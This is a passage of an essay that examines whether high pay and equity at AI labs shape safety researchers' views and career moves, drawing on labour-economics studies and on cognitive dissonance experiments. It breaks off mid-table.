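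Warnings also attract attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, says Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew an enormous response partly because "fear sells". He thinks Coxon had no idea this response was coming, so the prospect of fame can't have motivated him. People who resign after him know that they might attract a large audience.

The approval of friends and allies is another factor. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, whom many people worried about AI have long admired, published a post against "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the idea that worried lab employees should quit and warn the public. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still supports a global pause and objects only to people who advocate mainly or exclusively for quitting. Mowshowitz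 thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes the fallback plan that Alexander wants to keep open. Safety-minded companies would build as large a lead as they can, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and considers Alexander one of his heroes, is very uncomfortable with this plan. He equates it with openly nationalistic plans to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". He blames a change in the Bay Area's AI scene, where he thinks people now reason on behalf of a small group of allies instead of a broad coalition.

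Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, finds Alexander's position distasteful, but notes that Alexander is facing a lot of criticism from people he respects, and doesn't want to win by sheer volume. A less established writer than Alexander might well have kept quiet in the face of that much criticism.

This episode complicates both views. Alexander doesn't work at a lab, so people can evidently defend staying at one without being paid by one. But if Buterin is right about the Bay Area, lab staff and their friends outside the labs may influence one another, so being outside a lab doesn't guarantee independence.

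The symmetry argument shows that outsiders aren't neutral. If lab researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and outsiders put it at 40%, we can't assume that 40% is unbiased and that the labs account for the difference. The evidence might support either number, or one in between.

Insiders and outsiders both face pressures on their views, but the financial pressures clearly aren't equally strong. No nonprofit can match Anthropic's stock awards, and the pay gap favours the less worried view on both sides. An insider who becomes too worried to stay gives up unvested shares, while an outsider who becomes less worried may lose some donors but can apply for a job that pays several times as much. Outsiders can also have a stake in the labs' success. Carlsmith already owned shares in public companies that do well when AI does, and nonprofits that receive donated lab equity will benefit if its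 price rises.

Social pressure on insiders and outsiders is harder to compare. It may push outsiders towards alarm as strongly as it pushes insiders towards reassurance, and some insiders work among very worried colleagues. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that AI pessimists also absorb their colleagues' views, but that people at a company whose product might destroy the world should meet a higher standard. The higher standard seems right even if both groups are equally biased, because a lab employee's mistake can directly affect what the lab builds.

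### Telling learning from rationalising

Researchers at labs see evidence that others don't. Benton, who left because he thought the companies were taking unprecedented risks, says the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies" and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. Some of what insiders see probably does change their minds, but it is hard to distinguish those changes from ones that happen because they suit a researcher's career.

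One useful test is whether people's views move in both directions. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's next model will be dangerous. An internal test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. Probability theory then fixes what the researcher should believe after each result:

| Result of the test | Chance of seeing it | Estimate of danger afterwards |
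|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 38% | 63% |
| Reassuring | 62% | 10% |

The researcher will probably become less worried, but an alarming result would raise the estimate a lot. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 30%. This holds for any test, provided the researcher's starting beliefs are consistent. Someone who expects a year at a lab to lower their estimate on average should therefore lower it before joining, or suspect that something other than evidence will lower it.

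In practice, the test's results are harder to interpret. Colleagues at one lab see the same research results, so encouraging ones could make them all less worried at once without any bias. Outsiders may also worry too much because they lack information that insiders have, in which case newcomers would keep becoming less worried for good reasons. A pattern across several labs, many questions and many years would be more convincing than a change in one team's views. Small concessions don't prove much either, since someone defending their employer can easily admit to minor faults.

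Another test is whether people can explain their new views to someone who doesn't trust them. Carlsmith's team at Open Philanthropy set itself this standard for its reasoning on AI. A thoughtful reader with no faith in its staff should be able to follow the reasoning, and then either agree or show where it went wrong. A lab researcher who has become less worried could try to meet the same standard. Confidentiality is an obstacle, because the most important evidence may be a result that the company won't release. But the researcher can often say what kind of result it was and what finding would have made them more worried. If they can't, outsiders have little reason to adopt their view.

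Writing down one's views before joining a lab also helps. Carlsmith published his in an essay, including some that are awkward for Anthropic, his new employer, and said that working out a plan for making superintelligence safe had made him more pessimistic. If he later puts the risk at 2%, readers can check which of the essay's reasons he has dropped and ask whether his explanation would satisfy someone who has never worked at Anthropic.

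## Whether higher pay moves researchers out of universities and nonprofits

Carlsmith gave several reasons for joining Anthropic, and his essay can't show whether he would have joined for a nonprofit salary. Economists who have studied the careers of thousands of AI researchers find that academics left universities more often as companies paid more. But none of their studies isolates the effect of pay or separates safety researchers from other AI researchers.

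### Professors who left for companies

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) counted the AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. They collected 14,532 LinkedIn profiles by searching for professors who mentioned AI and for people who had reviewed papers for three large AI conferences. After they dropped adjuncts and others who had never been on the tenure track, 4,086 profiles remained. They recorded a departure whenever a profile showed a new job at a company.

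They found 211 departures, 149 to join a company and 62 to found a start-up. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the professors, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 a year in 2017 and 2018. The professors who left were also increasingly prominent. At universities that lost someone, they accounted for about 5% of AI professors' citations between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% in 2018.

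"Departure" is slightly misleading, because 70 of the 211 professors kept a university post alongside the new job. But the count also misses professors who don't use LinkedIn. When Gofman and Jin checked four universities, the LinkedIn profiles they used covered an average of 71% of the AI professors.

After rising, departures fell from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), an annual collection of AI statistics to which Gofman and Jin contributed. (The 42 presumably comes from an earlier version of their count.) Numbers this small can easily differ by nine from one year to the next by chance, so not much follows from the drop.

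Gofman and Jin mainly studied how the departures affected students. For each of 84 universities, they compared the share of AI professors who had left with the number of graduates who later founded AI start-ups. Their regression controlled for permanent differences between universities, changes that affected all universities in the same year, and the ranking of the computer science department. A one-standard-deviation rise in departures of tenured professors, four to six years before a class graduated, was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders in that class and about 20% less early funding for their start-ups. Departures closer to graduation had no significant effect, which suggests that students lose most when the professor leaves before they arrive. Start-ups in other areas of information technology showed no similar decline, so general trouble at the university is a less likely explanation.

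Although professors did not leave at random, this is reasonable evidence of how their departures harmed students. It does not show why they left, because pay was not randomly assigned and Gofman and Jin did not measure it. They call the millions of dollars on offer a likely trigger, but also mention companies' computing power, data and the chance to put research to use on a large scale.

### Pay and departures since 2001

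In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked published papers to US Census Bureau employment records to track the pay of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, adjusted to 2015 dollars. In 2001, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned at least $595,000 a year, and the top 1% in universities earned at least $301,000. By 2021, those thresholds had risen to $1.94 million and $392,000, and the gap between them had grown about fivefold.

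Over the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. If nobody came back, a university would lose about 20% of its researchers in ten years at the lower rate and about 29% at the higher one. That is a serious loss for a department, but the increase is fairly small given that the pay gap grew fivefold. This suggests either that most academics aren't very sensitive to pay or that most of them never had an offer that reflected the gap.

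The second explanation probably accounts for a large part of it. Akcigit and colleagues estimated the typical mover's gain by comparing academics who went to industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university. After the move, the first group's earnings rose 63% relative to the second's. The same comparison gives 23% among scientists in general. A 63% raise is large, but much smaller than newspaper reports of pay packages suggest.

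Comparing movers with other movers is sensible because both groups were willing to change jobs. But the people who chose industry may have cared more about money or had better offers. And the raise someone received when moving doesn't show whether they would have moved for half as much.

The study has two further limits as evidence about safety researchers. It classes every employer outside higher education as industry, so it would count a professor who left Berkeley for a small safety nonprofit as having moved to industry. Its records stop in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and before the stock awards that labs now give.

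### Which researchers companies hire

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) comes closest to an experiment. It uses data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' reports on both rejected and accepted papers. Whether ICLR accepts a borderline paper is partly luck, so the study compares accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar referee scores, backgrounds and job histories. The sample is about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020.

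Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about three percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest among students and postdocs. A lucky acceptance probably changes how employers see a researcher more than it changes what the researcher wants from a career. So the result is good evidence that companies' interest moves people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but it doesn't show which part of the job attracted them. The six companies include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

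Acceptance raised male students' chance of joining a top company but not of getting a tenure-track job, while for female students it raised only the chance of a tenure-track job. Either men and women reacted differently, or employers treated them differently. The difference is hard to explain if everyone simply takes the highest-paid job available, unless the companies were less interested in the women.

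Companies mostly recruit promising young researchers. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions are the most likely to move. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, on Schneier on Security, reports results from a model based on nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations.

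These are the people to whom companies would offer the most money, so the pattern fits with pay attracting them. But they could also do the most with a company's computers, so access to those could explain the pattern too. An earlier study of careers, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), had no salary data and could not separate the two motives.

In the 2021 study, movers' citations rose at first and then slipped, and the 2025 study found that their work became less novel. Movers also publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that publications fell by about 64% three years after the move, relative to academics who changed universities. Miserocchi and colleagues found a fall of about 57% after five years for people who joined top companies, relative to people who took tenure-track jobs. Some of the missing work may exist as internal research,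 and patents rose sharply, but a researcher who cares about publishing would still see the change as a loss.

### New PhDs since 2022

More recent figures on new graduates seem to contradict the story of a growing exodus. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024. The report's summary adds that the share going to industry "has stayed flat" and that all of the growth went to academia. Its own chart gives a different picture:

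| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of graduates going to industry stayed flat, while industry's share fell by 12 percentage points. Academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. If industry had kept its 2022 share, it would have hired about 342 of the 2024 graduates instead of 288.

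Pay at the labs was climbing during these years, but the figures record where new PhDs went and not what they were offered, so I don't think they show that money doesn't attract them. Companies may have wanted only about 280 new AI PhDs a year, in which case more graduates would go to universities as classes grew, whatever the salaries were. High pay for famous researchers also doesn't necessarily mean high pay for beginners. Another possibility is that more graduates preferred academic work.

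Stanford HAI's claim that the trend challenges the idea of a brain drain is too strong. A department can hire more new PhDs in the same year that it loses its best-known professors, and companies still take most graduates. If we also count graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations, industry's share rose from 44.4% in 2010 to 65.7% in 2019, then levelled off and was about 63% in 2024.

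### Accepting less pay for preferred work

Economists have a standard explanation for why anyone stays in a university at a fraction of the pay. A compensating differential is the extra pay that makes up for a job's drawbacks, or the pay that people give up for its attractions. A researcher with offers from a lab and a nonprofit would take the lab job if

*lab pay − nonprofit pay > value of the nonprofit work − value of the lab work*

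where the researcher puts a money value on everything about each job except the pay.

These values are hard to measure because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so comparing different people's jobs can hide the pay they give up for freedom. Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the offers each biologist received when they had several at once. He found that employers who let their scientists take part in open science tended to offer the same person lower pay.

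People also differ in how much they care about pay. Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann surveyed science and engineering PhD students for *A Taste for Science?* (2010). Those who preferred industry had less of a "taste for science", meaning they cared less about things like publishing and choosing their own projects. They cared more about salary and access to resources.

Safety researchers' beliefs about the value of the work can draw them to labs or keep them away. Those who think safety research does the most good at labs would join one for equal pay, while those who think labs are making a catastrophe more likely might refuse any salary.

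Suppose that 100 safety researchers each have an offer from a lab and another from a nonprofit. At equal pay, 40 would choose the lab. Another 30 would need up to $200,000 a year more to choose it, 20 would need between $200,000 and $1 million more, and 10 would refuse at any salary. The lab would therefore get 70 of them if it paid $200,000 more than the nonprofit, and 90 if it paid $1 million more.

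In this invented example, 50 of the 90 people at the lab came because of the pay and the other 40 did not, so each of the views described earlier is right about some of the staff. The ten who stay out are the ones who object most strongly to labs. A large enough pay gap can therefore leave the nonprofits with the field's harshest critics of the labs, and the two groups can differ widely in their opinions even if no one has changed their mind.

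Many safety researchers who work outside the labs may never have had a lab offer, so we can't infer from their number how many people would refuse the money. A survey modeled on Stern's would ask researchers who had offers from both inside and outside the labs what each offer was worth and which they chose.

### Pay, computing power and data

Labs offer researchers high pay along with computing power, data and access to unreleased models, and all of these have grown more valuable over the same period. Top industry pay began rising rapidly in the early 2010s, when large image collections and faster chips made it possible to train much bigger neural networks. Universities struggled to afford the equipment at about the same time as their salaries fell behind. Akcigit and colleagues list the widening pay gap and the cost of computing among the reasons researchers leave universities. Pay and departures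 rose together in their data, but that isn't enough to determine how many of the departures were due to pay.

The timing of one change suggests that access to data and computing power helps draw researchers to large companies. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which works better with more data and computing power. Afterwards, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who moved each year to large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other employers stayed flat. The large companies had the data and computers, but they also had the money and could have raised their offers when the research became more profitable.

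Anthropic's programme for visiting safety researchers provides each fellow with about $15,000 a month for computing. A full year at that rate would cost $180,000, nearly as much as the highest salary on the US federal pay scale. A university that matched a lab's salaries would still have to find that sum for every researcher to provide the same computing. The sum doesn't cover training frontier models, which fellows don't do.

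Some academics get part of what industry offers without leaving. Among AI researchers whose main job was at a university, the share with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. These figures leave out much consulting work. A part-time post can bring in money, computing power or both, so taking one doesn't show which of the two a researcher wanted.

Separating the effect of pay from that of computing resources would require cases in which one changed and the other didn't. A funder could give large computing budgets to randomly chosen university safety groups, leave salaries alone, and see whether fewer of their members went to labs. Pay also sometimes varies on its own. In 2016, while still a nonprofit, OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, more than $1.9 million, a sum that Gofman and Jin mention. A rich enough nonprofit can evidently compete on pay, though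 few safety groups have donors on that scale.

### Where safety researchers go after training

The best-documented safety researchers are alumni of training fellowships. MATS, the largest of these programmes, pairs about 120 fellows at a time with experienced mentors. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS during a fundraising campaign, said that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% founded safety organisations or teams, but he did not say how many work at labs.

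*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles to track more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. About 80% were still in AI safety, and most of those worked at nonprofits. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The author classified people partly with AI tools and partly by personal judgement, and describes the results as "directional".

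If most fellowship alumni who stay in the field work at nonprofits, the pay gap has not drawn all researchers away from nonprofits. But this is weak evidence of how people respond to a lab offer, because most fellows are early in their careers and labs compete hardest for people with a research record.

MATS's own surveys have a different weakness, which is that many alumni don't answer them. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey answered by 72 alumni, 46% of those asked. Of these, 49% had jobs in alignment or control, the two main kinds of technical safety research, and 29% were doing independent research. That 49% is about 35 people, out of roughly 157 asked. The true share of those 157 with alignment or control jobs could be anywhere from 22% to 76%, depending on what the people who didn't answer were doing.

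Three alumni told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities, and two of them described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One said the job covered alignment as well. Critics worry most about moves like these, in which someone trains as a safety researcher and then works on making models more powerful. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and alumni who had made such a move might be less inclined to answer a safety programme's survey.

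When MATS repeated the survey in 2025, it got 123 replies. According to an analysis of them, the respondents are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The analysis also includes a column headed "frontier lab", with figures between 50% and 100% for each cohort. These figures can't be taken as the share of alumni who work at labs, because the column has no clear definition and 94% of respondents in the latest cohort also count as working at a safety organisation.

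Anthropic's fellowship gives better evidence of how people respond to an offer. In a job advertisement, the company says that more than 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. It also says that more than 35% of past fellows joined it full-time to work on AI safety. If both figures cover roughly the same cohorts, about seven in eight of those who got an offer accepted it.

That is a very high rate, but these fellows are a self-selected group. The advertisement is for people who would be interested in a full-time job at Anthropic, so those with strong objections presumably don't apply. By the time of the offer, fellows have also worked with Anthropic's researchers and used its computing budget. The acceptance rate might have been nearly as high at half the salary.

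There is even less evidence on experienced researchers who move between nonprofits, governments and labs. Individual researchers have moved in both directions. Carlsmith left a funder for Anthropic, Benton left Anthropic for METR, and Leung went from OpenAI to the UK government. Nobody can calculate rates from such cases without a census of the field, and the rates matter because the groups differ so much in size. If ten technical researchers moved each way in a year, then on the 2025 estimates the labs would lose 11% of their 90, and the nonprofits and small companies would lose 3% of their 350.

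### Vesting, the Anthropic listing and the decision to stay

Pay can also affect where researchers work by keeping them at a lab they would otherwise leave. If unvested equity does this, resignations should be rare in the weeks before a large block of shares vests and common just afterwards. A company could easily check its personnel records for this pattern.

Even a clear pattern would need careful interpretation. An employee who decides to quit in month ten and waits until month twelve for the shares has only delayed leaving by two months. Equity has a much larger effect on someone who keeps waiting for the next block of shares, and that person may never appear among the resignations. Some people leave without waiting, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested.

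Palazzolo asked whether Anthropic's stock-market listing will lead to an exodus. It is too early to tell, because the listing is only a few weeks old and staff still can't sell most of their shares. A rush of departures as those restrictions end would suggest that some people had been staying for the money. Few departures would be harder to interpret, since staff might be happy in their work or waiting for the rest of their shares.

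The listing offers a rare chance to study pay separately from computing power. Suppose Anthropic hired two similar safety researchers a few months apart and promised each the same dollar value of stock. If the share price doubled between the two grants, the earlier recruit received twice as many shares and now has about twice as much at stake for each year still to vest. Both have access to the same computers, colleagues and unpublished results. If earlier recruits are less likely to resign at the same stage of vesting, the extra equity is the most plausible reason.

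The comparison would work best with recruits hired around the same time, because Anthropic's earliest staff differed from later ones in their views as well as their shareholdings. It would also need the dates of each employee's equity grants and resignation, which the company has but outsiders don't.

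## What cognitive dissonance research predicts about dangerous, well-paid work

High pay may persuade a researcher to join a lab despite doubts about its work. Those doubts might then fade, because cognitive dissonance is unpleasant and people can often relieve it more easily by changing a belief than by changing jobs. Bengio's discomfort eventually made him take the danger seriously instead, but psychologists have mostly studied how people come to believe in what they have already done.

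Cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957, predicts that the best-paid people change their beliefs the least. The evidence for this prediction is weaker than most textbooks suggest.

### The $1 and $20 experiment

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports an experiment on 71 male students at Stanford. (This is the psychologist James Carlsmith, not the Joe Carlsmith who joined Anthropic.) Each student did two tasks that were meant to be dull. He spent half an hour putting 12 spools on a tray, emptying it and refilling it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time.

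The experimenter then pretended that the study was over. He explained that some participants heard beforehand that the tasks were fun, and that the assistant who usually told them so had just cancelled. He asked the student to fill in and to stay on call. He offered some students $1 for this and others $20, which is more than $200 in today's money. The student then told a young woman in the waiting room, who was working for the experimenters, how enjoyable the tasks had been. When she replied that a friend had found the experiment boring, most students insisted that it was interesting.

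Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group the student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The students believed this interview was part of a separate review of the psychology department's experiments. A control group did the tasks and the interview without praising the tasks to anyone.

| Group (20 students each) | Average rating of the tasks |
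|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 |
| Paid $1 | +1.35 |
| Paid $20 | −0.05 |

The students who got $1 rated the tasks much higher than the control group did, while those who got $20 rated them about the same. Festinger's explanation is that a student who lied for $20 knows why he did it, while one who lied for $1 has little excuse and can feel better by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad and that he hardly lied at all.

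Festinger and Carlsmith put this as a ratio. The discomfort depends on

*conflicting reasons ÷ (conflicting reasons + supporting reasons)*

where each reason counts according to its importance. Suppose that knowing the tasks were dull has a weight of 4, and that a $1 payment has a weight of 1 and a $20 payment a weight of 12. The ratio is then 4/5, or 0.8, for the student who got $1 and 4/16, or 0.25, for the one who got $20. (The weights are invented, since nobody knows how to measure them.) The discomfort is greatest when the payment is only just enough to get the person to act. Anything above that makes it smaller.

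Festinger and Carlsmith's secret recordings of the conversations don't support another possible explanation, that the students paid $1 argued harder and so persuaded themselves. Two raters who didn't know how much each student was paid scored the recordings. If anything, the students paid $20 were slightly more persuasive.

But the experiment was small, and the researchers excluded 11 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some were suspicious or refused the money. Two told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to praise it, and another demanded her phone number so that he could explain. These students were probably the least likely to end up believing the lie, so excluding more of them from the $1 group may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

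### What the theory implies about lab pay

If cognitive dissonance theory is right, a large salary makes it easier for researchers to keep their doubts about a lab. Someone who can say "I have doubts about this place, but they pay me a fortune" has fully explained why they work there, so they feel less pressure to talk themselves out of those doubts. The theory predicts larger changes of view among researchers whose pay doesn't explain their choice.

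Suppose three researchers have equally serious doubts about a lab that offers each of them $1 million a year. The first would have come for $300,000, and the second would have refused anything less than $1 million. The third left a trading firm that paid her $1.5 million, because the lab's stated mission appealed to her. The salary gives the first researcher far more justification than he needed for taking the job, so he has the least reason to change his mind about the lab. It gives the second only just enough. The third can't justify her move by the money, so she will be under the most pressure to believe that the lab is doing good.

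So a researcher's salary matters less than how far it exceeds the minimum they would have accepted. Two people on the same salary could face different pressures, and a study that compared beliefs only with pay would miss this. Taking a pay cut also doesn't show that someone's judgement is unbiased. Many of Anthropic's early staff came for the mission, and on this theory they had more need than later recruits to believe in it, at least once the company began doing things that troubled them.

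A researcher who turns down $1 million a year at a lab to work at a nonprofit can also justify the sacrifice by becoming more certain that the labs are dangerous. The theory therefore predicts that views will harden on both sides, most of all among people who nearly chose the other way.

People can also reduce dissonance without changing their minds about the risk. Festinger and Carlsmith asked their students to rate the experiment's scientific importance, since a student could excuse the lie by deciding that it served an important purpose. The $1 group gave higher ratings than the $20 group, though the difference could well be due to chance. A lab researcher could similarly keep believing that AI might kill everyone while coming to think it vital that their lab stays ahead. Zarkesh described this kind of pressure at Anthropic.

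*Crime and Punishment Again* (1986), by the economist William Dickens, works out what could happen when the outside incentive later disappears. It starts from experiments in which adults forbade children to play with an attractive toy, threatening some with severe punishment and others with mild. Several weeks later the children were in the room with the toy again, without any threat, and those who had heard the severe threat were more likely to play with it. The usual interpretation is that the mildly threatened children had needed another reason to obey, and had decided that they didn't much want the toy.

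Dickens turned this into a two-period model of crime. In the first period, people decide whether to commit a crime under normal circumstances. They feel uncomfortable unless their choice seems clearly better than the alternative, and they can make it seem so by changing what they believe the crime is worth. In the second period, they face a tempting opportunity and must act on the beliefs they formed in the first. In his numerical example, once the punishment reaches about 1,043 units, people convince themselves that crime is worth less, and only 4% give in to the later temptation. As the punishment rises to 1,500 units, they need less convincing, and the share who give in rises to 35%. Above that, harsher punishment deters crime in the ordinary way.

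If high pay works like a severe threat, researchers who joined a lab for a fortune will still have their doubts once they have the money, and some may then leave or speak out. Those who joined for little more than they could earn elsewhere will have talked themselves out of their doubts and will stay. The staged release of Anthropic's shares is a chance to look for this pattern among people hired around the same time.

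Researchers may not think of their pay as the reason for working at a particular lab. Twenty dollars for a two-minute favour was obviously payment for the favour. A researcher with similar offers from Anthropic and OpenAI can't use the salary to explain choosing one over the other, though it might justify working in the industry. In that case, the researcher would still need to believe that the chosen company was the better one.

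### Bem's rival explanation

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem explained the 1959 result without relying on discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often don't know their own attitudes directly and infer them much as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. A student paid $1 to say the tasks were fun concludes that he must have enjoyed them, because the money can't explain why he said it, while a student paid $20 concludes that he said it for the money. Bem supported this by describing the experiment to other people and asking them to guess how the students felt. Their guesses followed the same pattern, although they had told no lies and had nothing to feel uncomfortable about.

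Both theories predict less change in the better paid, so the $1 and $20 experiment can't distinguish between them. They differ over whose beliefs are likely to change. Bem's explanation is most plausible for people whose attitudes are vague. A young researcher who has never thought much about whether a company should test its own models might do that work for a year and conclude that they must approve of it. Bem's explanation is less plausible for someone like Joe Carlsmith, who had written at length about the risks before he joined Anthropic and doesn't need to infer his opinions from his job. Dissonance should affect people with strong views more, because they have a sharper conflict to resolve.

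Psychologists tried to separate the two theories by testing whether discomfort is necessary for attitude change. In a 1974 experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper, some people took a pill before arguing against their own views and were told it would make them tense. The pill contained no drug, but it gave them something else to blame for their tension, and they changed their attitudes less. Bem's theory can't easily explain this. But the experiment divided 70 people among seven conditions, and results from groups of ten are often unreliable.

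### The 2024 replication

By the late 1960s most researchers had stopped varying the payment and instead varied whether people had a free choice. Having no choice gives people an excuse for acting against their beliefs, just as a large payment does. People who act freely and for no good reason have no such excuse.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this on a far larger scale than anyone had before. They based the design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, who had used ten people per group and reported a very large effect. For the new study, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them after exclusions. The team registered its hypotheses, sample size and main analyses before collecting data.

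Nearly all the laboratories used a proposal to raise tuition fees, which students strongly opposed. The experimenter stressed to one group that they were free to refuse, then gave them up to five minutes to write arguments for the proposal. The experimenter instructed a second group to write such arguments. A third group was free to refuse but wrote about other topics that a university committee should look into. Most participants had given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person's opinion changed.

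| Group | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, instructed to | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

People who were free to refuse felt they had more choice, as intended, but they changed their views no more than people who were following instructions. The study had enough participants to detect even a small difference. Whether or not they had a choice, people who wrote in favour of the policy ended up about half a point more favourable to it than people who wrote about something else, but they remained firmly opposed.

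The third group's support also rose by nearly half a point, although its members wrote nothing in favour of higher fees. Arguing for the policy therefore accounts for only about half of the one-point change in the other two groups.

The replication did not vary pay, so it didn't directly test the $1 and $20 result, but it does weaken the case for it. Pay and lack of choice are both supposed to work by giving people an outside reason for what they did, so if lack of choice makes no difference to beliefs, we should be less confident that pay does. The prediction that well-paid lab staff are protected from dissonance now rests mainly on old experiments with small groups.

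Some critics think the instructed group still felt too free. Its average of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so its members may have felt responsible for their essays and experienced dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply that the equivalent group reported even more freedom in nine earlier studies, whose researchers all interpreted their results as support for the theory. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments of this type, most with fewer than 25 people in each condition. They agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove the theory, since it tested only one of several methods.

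The cause of the half-point change is less clear. Both groups that argued for higher fees felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than the third group, which fits dissonance better than Bem's account. But if discomfort pushes people to change their minds, the most uncomfortable students should have ended up more favourable to the policy, and among those who were free to refuse, they ended up the least favourable. This may be because the students who hated the policy most found the essay the most unpleasant to write. A simpler possibility for the half-point change is that students spent five minutes thinking of good arguments for higher fees and found some of them convincing.

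That simpler process could easily operate at a lab. A safety researcher might help write a report explaining why a new model is safe enough to release, or defend the company's plans to a journalist. Judging by the replication, this could shift their views a little even if a manager assigned the work, and a high salary might not prevent it. A job also involves far more than five minutes of argument, and repetition might build up a large change over several years or add nothing to the first small one. We can't tell which from the replication, because it measured attitudes immediately after the essay.

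The theory has also changed considerably since 1957, which makes it harder to test. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, observed that newer versions were more about protecting self-esteem than keeping one's beliefs consistent, and that they might amount to a different theory. The self-esteem version better fits the discomfort that Zarkesh described among altruists at Anthropic. But people can protect their self-esteem in many ways. A worried researcher could become less worried, or could stay worried and pledge half their shares to charity, move to a safety team or sign an open letter. Sleegers and colleagues warn that a theory with so many possible outcomes is difficult to prove wrong. If a researcher's estimate of the risk stays at 30% after five years at a lab, a supporter of the theory can always say that the researcher reduced the dissonance in some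 other way.

### How a choice can look like a change of mind

Other long-standing evidence for dissonance comes from the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of products, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate everything again. Typically they rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Dissonance researchers took this as evidence that people justify their choices by changing their preferences. The equivalent in AI safety would be a researcher who was torn between two job offers, took the one from a lab, and then came to think it had always been much the better option.

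Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings could move apart in this way even if nobody changed their mind. Ratings are imprecise, so someone who gives two products a 6 may usually like one slightly more, and will probably choose it. When they rate both again, their ratings will probably move closer to that usual preference, say to 6.5 for the chosen product and 5.5 for the other. The choice and the second ratings both reflect a preference that the first ratings missed.

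Chen and Risen checked this by having some participants rank the items twice before choosing. The choice could not have affected either ranking, yet the items they later chose had already tended to rise between the first ranking and the second. A similar rise in the ordinary version of the experiment is therefore not enough to show that choosing changes preferences. Choosing may still change them, since Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled experiments that controlled for this problem and found an effect. Others have looked for different data. The plan for *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, for instance, cites concerns about free-choice experiments as a reason to reanalyse the 2024 replication.

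This matters for any study of lab staff, because it means that surveying people before and after they take a job may not separate selection from influence. Suppose that 200 safety researchers all answer 30% when a survey asks for the chance of an AI catastrophe. People's answers vary with their mood and the latest news. On a typical day, half of them would say 25% and the other half 35%. The less worried half take jobs at labs and the rest go to nonprofits. A year later, a second survey catches everyone on a typical day:

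| | First survey | Typical answer all along | Second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
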